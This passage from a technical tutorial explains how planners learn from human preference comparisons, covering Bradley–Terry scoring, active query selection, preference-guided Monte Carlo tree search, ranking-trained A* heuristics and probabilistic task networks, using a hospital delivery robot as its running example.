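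**Credit assignment.** A program that scores steps usually adds up the step scores to get the score of an episode, and the operator's answer only concerns these totals. If plan A totals −8.3, a neural network could spread this evenly over ten minutes, assign most of it to the three crossings, or assign all of it to the moment the robot left the pharmacy. Deciding how to divide the total among the steps is called the credit assignment problem. All three divisions fit the operator's answer equally well, although further comparisons would rule some of them out.

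This problem hardly arises with the two features above, because every minute lowers the score by 0.68 and every crossing by 0.47, wherever they occur. It can be serious when a network learns step scores from raw states. *PRIMT* (2025) compared learned step scores with the true ones in simulation and found that the baseline networks gave steps noisy or erratic scores, even if they captured preferences between whole trajectories. Such errors are tolerable when a planner only compares complete plans, but not when it has to judge half-finished ones, because that depends on crediting the right part of a plan for the score.

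Shorter clips are one remedy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used whole trajectories, and it suggests that credit assignment caused the noise in its results, a problem that shorter segments would resolve. But a nurse can't judge a whole delivery from four seconds of it. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the long trajectories and gives the steps unequal weights in the sum. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid step scores altogether. They update the agent's policy using a segment's advantage, meaning how much better the segment was than expected, and this outperformed existing methods on simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks. (All of these sums also assume that people judge what a run collected, and not its regret, which is how far its decisions fell short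 of the best available ones.)

### Keeping a distribution over weights

Gradient descent produces one set of weights and no indication of how far to trust it. The Bayesian version keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities after each answer:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w).

p(w) is the belief before the answer, P(answer | w) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and the sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to one.

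We use the same two plans and fix the weight on time at −1 to keep the arithmetic short. We assume that a ward crossing is as bad for the operator as 0, 0.5, 1 or 2 extra minutes, and that all four values are equally likely at first. The operator again prefers B.

| Cost of a crossing in minutes | Belief before | Chance of preferring B at this cost | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12% | 5% |
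| 0.5 | 25% | 38% | 17% |
| 1 | 25% | 73% | 33% |
| 2 | 25% | 98% | 44% |

The answer nearly rules out the idea that crossings don't matter, but it barely helps distinguish a penalty of one minute from a penalty of two. The update after the next answer starts from the last column.

With more features, listing every possible weight vector becomes impractical, so programs usually keep a sample in which likely vectors appear more often. Neural networks have too many weights even for this. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a method that tracks uncertainty along only 200 directions in which the network's weights can vary. It updates the belief with each new answer without retraining on the earlier ones, which made it about five times as fast as training a group of separate networks. Across 12 simulated control tasks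 with 60 questions each, it predicted preferences at least as well as four other methods. A program generated those answers from a single hidden reward. None of the methods predicted answers from a crowd of real people well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to the annotators wanting different things.

### Choosing the next question

A distribution over weights can also show which question to ask next. Active query selection picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison is expected to reduce the uncertainty most. The usual measure is information gain:

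gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. It is 1 for a fifty-fifty answer and 0 for a certain one, so a comparison can yield at most one bit. H(answer) measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of what the operator will say. The term after the minus sign measures how unsure the operator would be, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is therefore one whose answer the program can't predict but the operator can give without hesitation.

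Starting from the last column of the table, compare two possible questions:

- **One crossing, or one extra minute?** The program puts the chance of the crossing-free run at 57%, but an operator with any of the four costs would waver. The expected gain is 0.07 bits.
- **Six crossings, or nine extra minutes?** The program puts the chance at 44%. Someone for whom a crossing costs two minutes would almost certainly accept the delay, and someone with a lower cost would almost certainly refuse it. The expected gain is 0.77 bits.

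The program is about equally unsure of both answers, but the question about six crossings teaches it ten times as much.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed choosing questions by information gain instead of volume removal, a popular method that tries to eliminate as many candidate weights as possible. If a robot might move at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, volume removal has it ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. They also proved that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question under volume removal but the worst possible one under information gain. In simulations their method learned faster, and users found its questions easier. The designer can also assign each question a penalty, such as for the operator's time, and the program stops when no remaining question is informative enough to outweigh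 its penalty.

Information gain depends on the Bradley–Terry model correctly predicting which questions are easy. The model treats a question as easy when the two options' scores are far apart, so the formula tends to favour extreme pairs. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that people also answer unreliably when two options have too little in common to compare. Their model assumes noisier answers for options far from the person's ideal, so the program chooses pairs that are moderately far apart.

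When Katz and colleagues used information gain to choose driving comparisons, one choice was between a car that repeatedly crashed into another vehicle and one that left the road and drove backward. They switched to drawing two sets of weights, both likely but clearly different, and showing the best drive under each. These drives usually look like something a driver might do, because each is the best under plausible weights.

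### CRED: changing the situation as well as the route

The building limits which preferences a comparison can reveal. If every corridor is quiet, no pair of routes will show how much the operator minds crowds. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the program change the simulated environment too, for instance by turning a grass path into gravel. For each environment it considers, the program draws a varied set of weights from its current belief, plans the best trajectory for each, and finds the pair with the highest information gain. An outer search looks for the environment whose best pair has the highest information gain.

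In simulations with ten artificial users, the learned scores correlated with the true ones at 0.98 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.91 for delivery navigation on a street map. In the navigation task, the correlation leveled off after about 16 questions.

Tung and colleagues then recruited 25 people, who each answered six questions per task with each of three methods. One alternative showed random trajectories in random environments. The other kept the environment fixed and showed trajectories based on the average of the current belief, with some random variation. The table gives medians.

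| | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Average belief, fixed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true score, tabletop | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the true score, navigation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant except against random trajectories on the tabletop task. Random trajectories had matched CRED in the navigation simulations, but they didn't have to reach the goal, and people found them harder to interpret. Simulated users don't get confused by a trajectory that doesn't reach the goal, so simulations can overstate how well a method works with people.

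The researchers set the "true score" themselves. They told participants to avoid passing over electronics, or to avoid asphalt roads, and then measured how well six answers conveyed that instruction. The study therefore shows that CRED's questions efficiently capture a clear preference, but not how well they work for people who are still discovering what they want. Participants also judged arrows drawn on pictures of invented scenes rather than finished episodes.

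### MAPLE: starting from what the operator has said

The examples so far began with every weight equally likely, which wastes questions if the operator can describe roughly what they want. *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) uses a language model to turn that description into a starting belief about the weights. The score is a weighted sum of named concepts, such as safety, scenery and time. The language model proposes weights several times, and the starting belief gives higher probability to sets of weights close to its proposals. Comparisons then update this belief through the Bradley–Terry model, and any explanation the operator adds goes back to the language model.

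The researchers tested MAPLE on routes built from OpenStreetMap data for American states, with ten concepts and 200 random pairs of start and destination. Simulated users drew on 50 written templates, which typically mention details such as a weekend drive with the family, no hurry, and a wish for nice views. The researchers picked the questions at random to isolate the effect of language.

After five answers, learning from comparisons alone predicted 79% of unseen preferences correctly, and MAPLE predicted 85% to 88%, depending on the language model. The extra true cost of the routes planned with the learned weights was 0.66 with comparisons alone and 0.22 to 0.34 with MAPLE. With more answers, the accuracy of comparisons alone approached MAPLE's. The description largely determined the proportions between the weights, which hardly changed as answers came in.

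A bad starting belief can make the results worse. In a second test, with a simulated household robot, one of the five language models inferred badly wrong weights from some instructions. This led to an extra cost of 3.90, compared with 1.40 when using comparisons alone.

MAPLE can also use a language model to filter its questions. The program ranks pairs by uncertainty, and the language model picks the first one it predicts the user can answer, based on earlier complaints about hard questions. On the map task this raised the share of answerable questions from 43% to 58%. But about 64% of all possible pairs were answerable, so picking at random would have produced slightly more answerable questions. This is probably because the ranking formula scores pairs by how unsure the user would be, averaged over the possible sets of weights, whereas information gain subtracts that quantity. Accuracy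 still improved clearly with the filter, so the answerable questions were useful. The language models date from 2024, and current ones would presumably be better filters.

The starting belief can also come from demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* sorts features by how well a person's demonstrations taught them. It keeps the learned weights for features the person handled consistently, treats the weights of neglected features as unknown, and pulls those of irrelevant features towards zero. Choosing questions by information gain then favours those about the neglected features. In simulation, this improved results by 13% after five questions, compared with trusting the demonstrations throughout. Telling the person to attend only to the neglected features helped at first. When there was only one such feature, however, results later declined because the answers no longer showed how to balance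 it against the others.

### Whether selection beats random questions

Christiano and colleagues trained several score networks and asked about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it performed worse than random selection. Dann and colleagues' pref-MCTS, the tree-search planner, draws its pairs uniformly at random. Zhou and Biyik compared several selection rules across five ways of tracking uncertainty, and only information gain always matched or beat random choice.

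Results for language models are weaker still. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters and found no consistent advantage for active selection, which made each cycle take about 20 times as long. However, they tested only one selection method, and AI judges gave the answers. When an operator has to watch two deliveries per question, the extra computing time matters less than the operator's time. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found that some established selection methods did worse than random sampling, while methods designed to pick pairs with a clear gap in quality did better.

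The best way to choose questions also depends on the stage of learning. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (2025) cites benchmarks in which choosing questions uniformly at random beat well-known selection methods when there were no earlier answers and few questions could be asked. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), a method that fixes a well-spread set of questions in advance did well early and then stalled, while asking about the most uncertain pairs worked slowly at first but caught up. A method combining the two beat both.

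For a planner with only a few weights, choosing comparisons by information gain seems worthwhile. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) reports that a predictive controller trained on 20 selected comparisons behaved much like one trained on 280. For a large network or a language model, random pairs are a sensible default until a test on the task itself shows that selected pairs work better.

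### Asking an expert during planning

*Preference-Guided Planning* (Das, Doppa and colleagues, 2018) instead has the planner ask while it is choosing among several ways to break down a task. The planner simulates each option a few steps ahead and turns the estimated results into probabilities. If the entropy of those probabilities exceeds 0.5, it asks a human expert, who answers with a rule, such as putting blocks on the table whenever there is space. The planner then applies the rule wherever it fits.

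The researchers tested this method on 11 standard planning domains and a new block-stacking domain, with ten minutes per problem. With this method, the planner solved more problems than with rules given in advance, questions at random moments, or no advice, and its plans were shorter on average. Rules given on request changed the planner's decision in 87% of the cases where they applied, compared with 77% for rules given in advance. The researchers played the expert themselves, so the test provides little evidence of how other people would cope in that role.

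Both approaches ask questions when uncertainty is high, but they address different uncertainties. CRED and MAPLE ask about what the person wants, and the answers improve the objective. Das and colleagues' planner asks which recipe leads to a short plan, and the expert's advice mainly improves the search. Giving that advice requires someone who understands planning problems and is available while the planner runs, whereas a nurse can compare two finished deliveries without knowing how the robot planned them.

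## Using the learned score to guide a planner's search

A planner has to choose a plan before the robot moves, and there are far more possible plans than it can list, so a preference score that can rank completed deliveries must also influence which plans the search examines. How it does this depends on the search algorithm. Monte Carlo tree search can apply almost any score to whole simulated trajectories, while A* needs costs that add up step by step and an estimate of the remaining cost.

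### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree from the current state. Each branch is a possible next step, and each node is the state it leads to. The planner repeats four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, it moves to the child node with the highest UCB1 value (explained below), and keeps going until it reaches a node without children.
2. Expansion: it adds the possible next steps from that node to the tree.
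3. Simulation: from one of the new nodes, it picks steps at random until nothing is left to do, then scores the resulting trajectory.
4. Backpropagation: it adds this score to the running average of every node it passed through and increases their visit counts.

When the planner has used up its simulations, the agent takes the first step with the best average, then plans again from the new state.

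UCB1 is the rule that decides where the next simulation goes:

UCB1(n) = s(n) + c × √(2 ln N / m(n))

Here s(n) is the average score of the simulations that passed through node n, m(n) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total number of simulations so far. The second term is large for nodes with few visits, so the search sometimes returns to an option that did badly at first. The constant c sets how often this happens. Its theoretical value in this version of the formula is 1, but engineers have to tune it, as *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* (2026) notes.

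Suppose the hospital robot's planner has run ten simulations, with c = 1.

| First step | Simulations | Average score | Exploration term | UCB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the ward | 7 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| Take the corridor | 3 | 0.1 | 1.24 | 1.34 |

The next simulation starts with the corridor, although its average is lower, because three simulations are weak evidence.

All of this happens in a simulator. *V-VLAPS* (2026), which applies tree search to robots, notes that the method has done especially well where a reasonably accurate simulator exists, as in chess and Go. A hospital simulator that leaves out the crowds would make the ward look better than it is, whatever score the planner uses.

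### pref-MCTS: scoring simulations by preference

Earlier schedulers of this kind mostly scored a simulated trajectory by counting the goals it achieved. In pref-MCTS, Dann and colleagues replaced that count with a learned preference score. A neural network, trained on the comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, computes the score from the trajectory features. The search then uses the average preference score of the simulations through node n as s(n), and is otherwise unchanged.

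Because each simulation runs to the end, the network only has to score complete trajectories. This avoids the credit assignment problem of working out how much each step contributed to the score. It also allows preferences to depend on context, so watering the garden can be worth less on a rainy day. Some versions of tree search save time by replacing the random simulation with an estimate of the current state's value, but they would no longer avoid the credit assignment problem.

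The change makes the search depend on the scale of the scores. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural scale, and fitting the same answers for longer can make them larger. If both averages in the table were ten times larger, UCB1 would be 2.81 for the ward and 2.24 for the corridor. The next simulation would then go to the ward, even though the order of preference is the same. With much larger scores, the search would hardly explore.

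Dann and colleagues therefore apply each newly trained score to a fixed set of reference trajectories and rescale it to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one on that set. A single value of c then works across different tasks. (Only the standard deviation matters for exploration, because adding a constant to every score raises every node's UCB1 value equally.)

Rescaling can't correct the relative sizes of the gaps between scores, which matter because the search averages good and bad simulations together. As in the example of the nurse and the unreliable lift, two scores that rank all plans identically can lead the planner to take different risks. Dann and colleagues plotted learned scores against true ones after 300 comparisons and found a roughly straight line. This is reassuring, but they suspect the line was straight only because the true scores they tested had no large gaps.

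### How many comparisons, and how often to retrain

Dann and colleagues first tested pref-MCTS with simulated users, each a formula that scored trajectories. The agent pursued ten goals at once, with several ways to achieve each, and every episode used newly generated goals and plans. They compared pref-MCTS with two schedulers. One counted goals and also produced the first batch of trajectories for pref-MCTS, and the other had direct access to the user's formula.

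When the simulated user valued some goals more than others, pref-MCTS matched the scheduler that knew the formula after about 80 comparisons. When the values also depended on a context with three possible settings, such as sunny, cloudy or rainy weather, its performance levelled off after about 250 comparisons, slightly below that scheduler's. Three contexts therefore took roughly three times as many comparisons, so a preference that changed completely across ten contexts could require many more. Dann and colleagues expect real preferences to be easier to learn, since some goals probably matter in any weather.

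A third simulated user cared about how quickly the agent achieved each goal. For this user, retraining frequency mattered, and retraining after every 100 comparisons did clearly worse than retraining after every 5 or 25. This is probably because the first scheduler ignored timing, so its trajectories almost never achieved the important goals quickly. A network trained on 100 pairs of these trajectories is poor at judging fast schedules. With more frequent retraining, better schedules enter the data early.

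The problem didn't arise when users only cared which goals the agent achieved, because the first scheduler sometimes achieved the valuable ones by luck. A hospital that wants to change something its planner has never tried to optimise should therefore start by collecting feedback in small batches, even if operators would rather give it all in one sitting.

### The study with ten people

Ten adults then guided an automated player in a simplified version of the video game Super Mario World. The player's goals were to complete the level and find a secret area, a mushroom and the character Yoshi. Each participant compared ten pairs of runs, the system retrained and planned new runs, and the participant compared ten more pairs. At the end, participants compared the average results of the original runs with those of the runs planned after each round of feedback.

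All ten participants preferred the adapted runs, seven of them strongly. The first ten comparisons were enough, and the second round brought no noticeable improvement. Judging all 20 pairs took less than five minutes. Participants' preferences varied but were mostly simpler than the formulas in the simulations, which may explain why the system learned them so fast. One participant with only a slight preference mainly wanted the player to complete the level, which the original runs already did 80% of the time.

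The participants were colleagues and students with a background in computer science. They also compared against a scheduler that weighted all four goals equally, which is easy to beat for anyone who preferred one goal over the others.

The choice of features is a bigger limitation. Participants read a summary of each run that listed the goals achieved, the completion time, the coins earned and the enemies defeated. The researchers chose these features, and the network used the same ones, so participants couldn't base a choice on anything the network didn't have. A nurse who watches a delivery could also judge it on details missing from such a list. Watching two deliveries also takes much longer than reading two short lists, so the five minutes are a poor guide to how long feedback on real episodes would take.

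The study shows that a tree search can use a few human comparisons to produce plans that people prefer. Tree search can also help choose the comparisons, as in *Preference Construction* (2025), where the branches are possible questions.

### A* and greedy search

A* and greedy search keep an open list of states that they have found but not yet expanded. Expanding a state means removing it from the list and adding the states that one more action can reach. A* always expands the state with the lowest total

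f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the cost of getting from the start to s and h(s) is the estimated cost from s to the goal. Greedy best-first search uses h(s) alone. A* stops when it selects a goal state for expansion, and not as soon as one appears on the list, because a cheaper route to the goal may still turn up. Weighted versions multiply g by a number below 1, which often makes the search faster and the plans more expensive, as *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) explains.

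*Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (Chrestien, Edelkamp and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which greedy search returns the worse plan even though the heuristic h is exactly right. Two routes lead from A to E. The route through B costs 8 + 3 = 11, and the route through C and D costs 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. The remaining cost is 3 from B and 8 from C. Greedy search expands B because 3 is less than 8, and returns the route costing 11. A* compares 8 + 3 with 2 + 8, expands C, and returns the route costing 10.

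To use a preference score in A*, a program has to express it as a cost of at least zero for each step. This is easy for a weighted sum of minutes and ward crossings. It is harder for a preference such as wanting the dishes done only if they are ready by 9:30, because the cost of a step then depends on the time, which the planner has to include in the state. The fitted weights must also have the right signs, or the robot could keep lowering its total cost by driving in circles.

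### Turning comparisons into costs

The most direct way to guide A* is to change the costs. *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning* (Mao, Warnell and colleagues, 2025) does this for off-road robots. The user clicks on two patches of ground in an image, says which is better to drive on, and sets the strength of the preference between 0 and 1. The method treats a strength of 0.2 as a 60% chance of preferring the better patch, and 0.4 as a 70% chance. Inverting the Bradley–Terry model converts these probabilities to cost differences of 0.41 and 0.85. A neural network takes the image and the preferences and assigns a cost to every spot on the map, and A* plans over these costs. The user can change the preferences without retraining the network.

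Mao and colleagues measured how much the cost of the planned paths exceeded that of the best possible paths, under the user's true costs. Their method had the lowest excess on five of seven aerial maps. One alternative was their earlier method, which uses only the order of the preferences. It couldn't represent a mild dislike, so it often rated a short path across slightly worse ground as poor when that path was the best choice.

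On the other two maps, however, the earlier method's excess cost was less than half as large. Mao and colleagues attribute this to variation between environments, but seven maps are too few to check that explanation. They also generated the preferences artificially, so it is unclear how well people can set the strength.

### Ranking states instead of estimating costs

Feedback can also change h. Chrestien and colleagues call a search strictly optimally efficient if it expands only states on the optimal path it returns. They prove that h produces such a search exactly when, at every step, the state on that path has a lower total than every other state on the open list.

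They describe the theorem as trivial, but it gives a useful training target because only the order of the states matters. In the example with two routes, greedy search finds the lower-cost one without any detour if h is 2 at C, 3 at B, 1 at D and 0 at E. The actual remaining costs at C and D are 8 and 4, so h estimates them wrongly, but the search still works because h always ranks the next state on the lower-cost route first.

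Training then means penalising wrong orderings. For each state sᵢ on the optimal path, and each state sⱼ that is on the open list at the same time but off the path, the loss for A* adds

ln(1 + e^(f(sᵢ) − f(sⱼ))).

For greedy search, h replaces f in the loss. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the two totals are equal, 0.007 if the total for the state on the path is lower by five, and 5.007 if it is higher by five. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with −f as the score, as if the state on the path had won a comparison against each of the others. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) uses the same kind of loss, with labels from an automatic verifier, to train a model that orders the moves in a search.

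Chrestien and colleagues tested the loss on eight planning domains, including block stacking, mazes with teleports, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They trained the same networks either to rank states or to estimate the remaining cost. In Sokoban and the mazes, the test problems were much harder than the training problems. The Sokoban networks, for example, were trained on puzzles with three boxes and tested on puzzles with up to seven.

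| Problems solved with A* | Network trained to rank | Network trained to estimate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 99% |
| Elevators | 91% | 36% |
| Sokoban with 7 boxes | 55% | 42% |
| Maze, 60 × 60 | 49% | 32% |
| Sliding puzzle, 7 × 7 | 39% | 32% |

With A*, ranking did better than cost estimation in all 16 test settings. In the elevator domain, the search expanded an average of 33 states after training on ranking and 657 after training on cost estimation. With greedy search, the ranking loss designed for it did better in 12 settings and tied in the other four.

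The training loss has to match the search algorithm. A* solved only 37% of the largest mazes when it used networks trained with the greedy loss. Ranking also doesn't guarantee plan quality on new problems, because the learned heuristic h can overestimate the distance to the goal.

Chen and Thiébaux (2024), in *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning*, found that when two next states are equally good, this kind of loss penalises the one that the example plan didn't take. Their version only requires that the chosen state be no worse than its alternatives, and that h fall along the plan by at least the cost of each action.

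With greedy search, the study's best ranking model solved 445 of 720 test problems, while the matching model trained to estimate costs solved 379. The whole lead comes from one domain, making snacks for children, where the ranking model solved 90 problems and the cost model solved 22. Over the other seven domains, the cost model solved 357 problems and the ranking model solved 355. Ranking is therefore a good default, but its advantage depends heavily on the domain.

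### Training pairs from a plan the operator preferred

The ranking experiments used solved problems with example plans from a planner, and involved no human preferences. Plans preferred by an operator could plausibly supply the training pairs instead, although this is an inference, not a result from the experiments.

Suppose the nurse prefers the corridor run to the ward run. The program replays the corridor run as if a search had found it. At the pharmacy, the open list contains the corridor entrance, the ward door and the lift. The corridor entrance should rank ahead of each of the other two, which gives two pairs. The program then expands the corridor entrance, and the next waypoint should rank ahead of everything else on the list, which still includes the ward door and the lift. With three options at each step, a ten-step plan gives 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 pairs from one judgement.

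Most of those pairs go beyond what the nurse said. She preferred the corridor to the ward, but she never saw a run that used the lift. A cautious approach would keep only the pairs that compare the corridor run with the ward run. It could also use Chen and Thiébaux's weaker condition, so that an equally good alternative isn't penalised.

Changing h may also be the wrong approach. Training h on the corridor run makes sense only if the current cost function already gives that run the lower cost. Otherwise, a heuristic trained to favour the corridor would conflict with the costs. It then seems better to update the cost weights first, let the planner solve a set of small deliveries exactly under the new weights, and train h on those solutions. This follows the procedure that Chrestien and colleagues tested, and the preferences affect planning only through the costs.

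The closest test of learning from choices on an open list comes from search and rescue. In *Learning Semantic Priorities for Autonomous Target Search*, Lodel, Wilde and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot looking for an object in an unfamiliar building. Its list contains the places where explored space borders unexplored space. An expert can step in during the search and choose where the robot goes next, and the program treats the chosen place as preferred to every other place on the list. Unlike the nurse, this expert could have chosen any of them. From these choices, the program learns how promising the objects near each place are, and the planner visits promising places earlier.

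After training on 30 episodes, the robot's median path to a bed was 36% shorter than with a planner that only tried to cover the building, and its path was shorter in 88% of test episodes. The robot still had a clear advantage after only five training episodes with 23 interventions in total. When it had to find one particular toilet in a building with three bathrooms, its path was about 15% shorter on average, because the objects it saw on the way gave fewer clues. The experts were simulated and made choices using nearly the same formula that the program assumed, so real experts would probably be harder to learn from.

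The planner still visits every place eventually. If the learned priorities are wrong, the robot loses time but doesn't miss the object.

### When the training plans disagree

Chrestien and colleagues warn that ranking losses are sensitive to conflicts between different solutions to the same problem in the training set. For example, if one solution requires the corridor entrance to rank ahead of the ward door and another requires the reverse, no heuristic h can satisfy both. The learned h then either follows the more common solution or ties the two states.

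In one example, an agent on a small grid must move four squares left and four squares down, which it can do in 70 equally short ways. A heuristic trained on one of these paths leads the search along that path. Training on two paths produces a tie at the first step, and the search can safely go either way. When trained on all 70, the heuristic still leads the search straight to the goal.

The conflicts do no harm here because all the paths are equally good, but plans that operators preferred may not be. If the day nurse prefers the corridor and the night nurse prefers the empty ward, a tie would send the robot through the ward at noon on some days. Adding the time of day to the state would resolve this conflict, since noon and midnight would then be different problems, but it wouldn't help if two nurses on the same shift disagreed.

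### When the costs change and the heuristic does not

Feedback that improves the cost function can make the planner worse if the heuristic h still reflects the old costs. In the earlier example used to fit the weights, plan A takes 10 minutes and crosses the ward three times, while plan B takes 12 minutes with no crossings. The operator preferred B, and two updates lowered the weight on each minute from 1 to 0.68 and raised the weight on each crossing from 0 to 0.47. With these rounded weights, plan A costs 8.21 and plan B costs 8.16, so the planner should now choose B.

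Suppose h(s) still counts each remaining minute as 1. After one minute, the robot would be at the ward door under one plan and at the corridor entrance under the other. The table shows the totals A* compares.

| State | Cost so far | Total with the old h | Total with h at 0.68 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward door, on plan A | 0.68 | 9.68 | 6.80 |
| Corridor entrance, on plan B | 0.68 | 11.68 | 8.16 |
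| Nurses' station, reached by plan A | 8.21 | 8.21 | 8.21 |

With the old h, A* expands the ward door and follows plan A. If the crossings are spread over the trip, the totals along the way stay well below 11.68. A* then selects the station at 8.21 and stops without expanding the corridor entrance. The robot drives through the ward again, and the operator has good reason to think the feedback had no effect.

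The heuristic h overestimates the remaining cost from the corridor entrance, giving 11 when the true cost is 7.48. With h at 0.68 per minute, A* still starts along plan A, but plan A's total reaches 8.21 after the third crossing. The corridor entrance has a lower total, 8.16, so A* switches to plan B and returns it.

Plan A is only 0.05 worse here, but the gap can be larger. If plan A crossed the ward six times, it would cost 9.62, and A* with the old h could still return it. The old h is at most 1/0.68, or about 1.47, times the true remaining cost, so the plan that A* returns can cost at most that many times as much as the best one.

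Lowering a weight can make the old h inadmissible, so A* may miss the best plan. If feedback raises a weight instead, the old h is still admissible and A* still finds the best plan, although it may expand more states.

### Repairing the heuristic

When the cost is a weighted sum of features, the planner can store a separate lower bound for each feature, such as the fewest minutes and the fewest crossings still needed from s. It then computes h(s) by multiplying each bound by its current weight and adding the results. No plan from s can have less of any feature than its lower bound, so h never overestimates the remaining cost, even when the weights change, as long as none is negative.

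An engineer can also test h after each update. A heuristic is consistent if h never falls by more than the cost of the step just taken:

h(s) − h(s′) ≤ cost of going from s to s′.

A consistent heuristic that is zero at the goal is also admissible. In the example, each minute of driving lowers the old h by 1 but costs only 0.68, so the old h would fail the test on the first logged step. Passing the test on logged steps doesn't prove that h is consistent everywhere, but the test is easy to run before the robot drives.

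A neural network that computes h directly has no separate bounds to reweight. One solution is to let it guide the search alongside a simple heuristic known to be admissible. *FlexPath* (Kim, Schönbrod and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to mark the parts of a map where a good path probably lies. The search tends to expand those parts first, and an ordinary distance estimate serves as the admissible heuristic. For shortest paths, *FlexPath* uses focal search, which only considers states whose total path length, as estimated with that heuristic, is within a set factor of the lowest on the open list. The paths it found were on average 0.2% longer than the shortest ones, and the search expanded about a sixth as many states as A*.

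Kim and colleagues then adapted the same network to other objectives, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. Where such a path existed, the planner found one in 96.2% of cases, compared with 83.6% for a conventional search with hand-made costs, and it expanded fewer states. The anchor estimates only distance, so it doesn't guarantee the clearance. The researchers also wrote these preferences as formulas, and they leave learning the trade-offs from users to future work. With full training, each new objective took about seven hours on one high-end graphics processor. Retraining the network after every 25 comparisons would be slow compared with reweighting stored bounds, which is almost instant.

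The other solution is to make the learned heuristic admissible by construction. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (2026) calls learning admissible heuristics an open problem and approaches it by dividing each action's cost among several simplified versions of the task. If the shares add up to no more than the full cost, the sum of the estimates for the simplified tasks can't exceed the true remaining cost. A model learns to predict good divisions, and a poor prediction slows the search but never makes h too high. In tests on six planning domains, the learned divisions could reduce the number of states expanded compared with simpler ways of dividing the costs.

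## Learning task breakdowns and constraints for symbolic planners

Step costs and search heuristics represent preferences as numbers. Symbolic planners also use written methods for breaking a task into smaller ones and written rules that every plan must satisfy. Feedback can change both, and an operator can sometimes read the result.

### Preferences as probabilities on methods

A hierarchical task network consists of tasks and methods, which are recipes for breaking tasks down. The planner starts from one task, such as "travel", and keeps replacing tasks with their parts until it has only actions the agent can carry out directly.

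Suppose "travel" has two methods. Going by train means buying a ticket, getting in and getting out. Going by bus means getting in, buying a ticket on board and getting out. The traveller could also hitchhike but hates it. No method includes hitchhiking, so the planner never considers it.

Milder preferences take the form of probabilities. In the example from Li and colleagues, the train method has a probability of 0.8 and the bus method 0.2. A plan's probability is the product of its methods' probabilities, and a more probable plan counts as preferred. A planner that minimises cost can use the same numbers by giving each method a cost of −ln p, where p is the method's probability. This cost is 0.22 for the train and 1.61 for the bus.

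The network can't express a preference for repetition, such as more sightseeing stops, because every extra use of a method multiplies the total by a number no greater than one. The methods also have no conditions, so in general the network can't represent a preference for trains over planes that applies only in Europe.

### Learning the methods from observed plans

Li and colleagues' learner receives only the actions that a user carried out. It first generates methods that could have produced those actions, then estimates each method's probability.

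The program invents methods by repeatedly replacing the most frequent pair of neighbouring steps with a new task, and by looking for repetition. Suppose one traveller buys a ticket, gets in and gets out, while another buys a day pass and gets in and out three times. "Get in, get out" is the most frequent pair, so it becomes a task called "ride". The plans are now "buy, ride" and "buy, ride, ride, ride". The program then adds a method that breaks a trip into a shorter trip followed by a ride, which fits both plans.

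A plan may fit several breakdowns, and the log doesn't show which one the user had in mind. The program therefore uses expectation-maximisation, which starts from random probabilities and alternates two steps:

1. For each observed plan, find the most probable breakdown under the current probabilities.
2. Set each method's probability to its share of the uses of its task. If "travel" occurs 50 times in these breakdowns and 40 of them use the train, the train method gets 0.8.

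The probabilities eventually settle, though not always on the best possible values. Methods that no breakdown uses drop to zero.

Li and colleagues tested the learner on simulated users, each a hidden network that generated plans. They measured the divergence between the hidden and learned networks' plans, which is zero when both networks produce each plan equally often. For hidden networks with 50 tasks and no repetition, expectation-maximisation reduced the divergence from 0.818 to 0.066.

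They also wrote two networks by hand and gave the learner 100 plans from each. The divergence was 0.04 for delivering packages and 0.52 for a gold-mining game, which involves more repetition. Even in the game, every plan the learned network produced had the steps in the right order: fetch the laser cannon, shoot the rock, fetch a bomb, take the gold.

### When people do what is possible

The learner described so far assumes that people most often do what they like best. But a student who would rather drive may walk every day because they don't have a car, and the learner would infer that the student prefers walking.

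To correct for this, the program also needs a list of the other plans that were possible each time. Suppose a traveller could choose between plane and train on four trips, and between train and bike on six others.

| | Plane | Train | Bike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices when plane and train were possible | 3 | 1 | – |
| Choices when train and bike were possible | – | 5 | 1 |
| Simple total | 3 (30%) | 6 (60%) | 1 (10%) |
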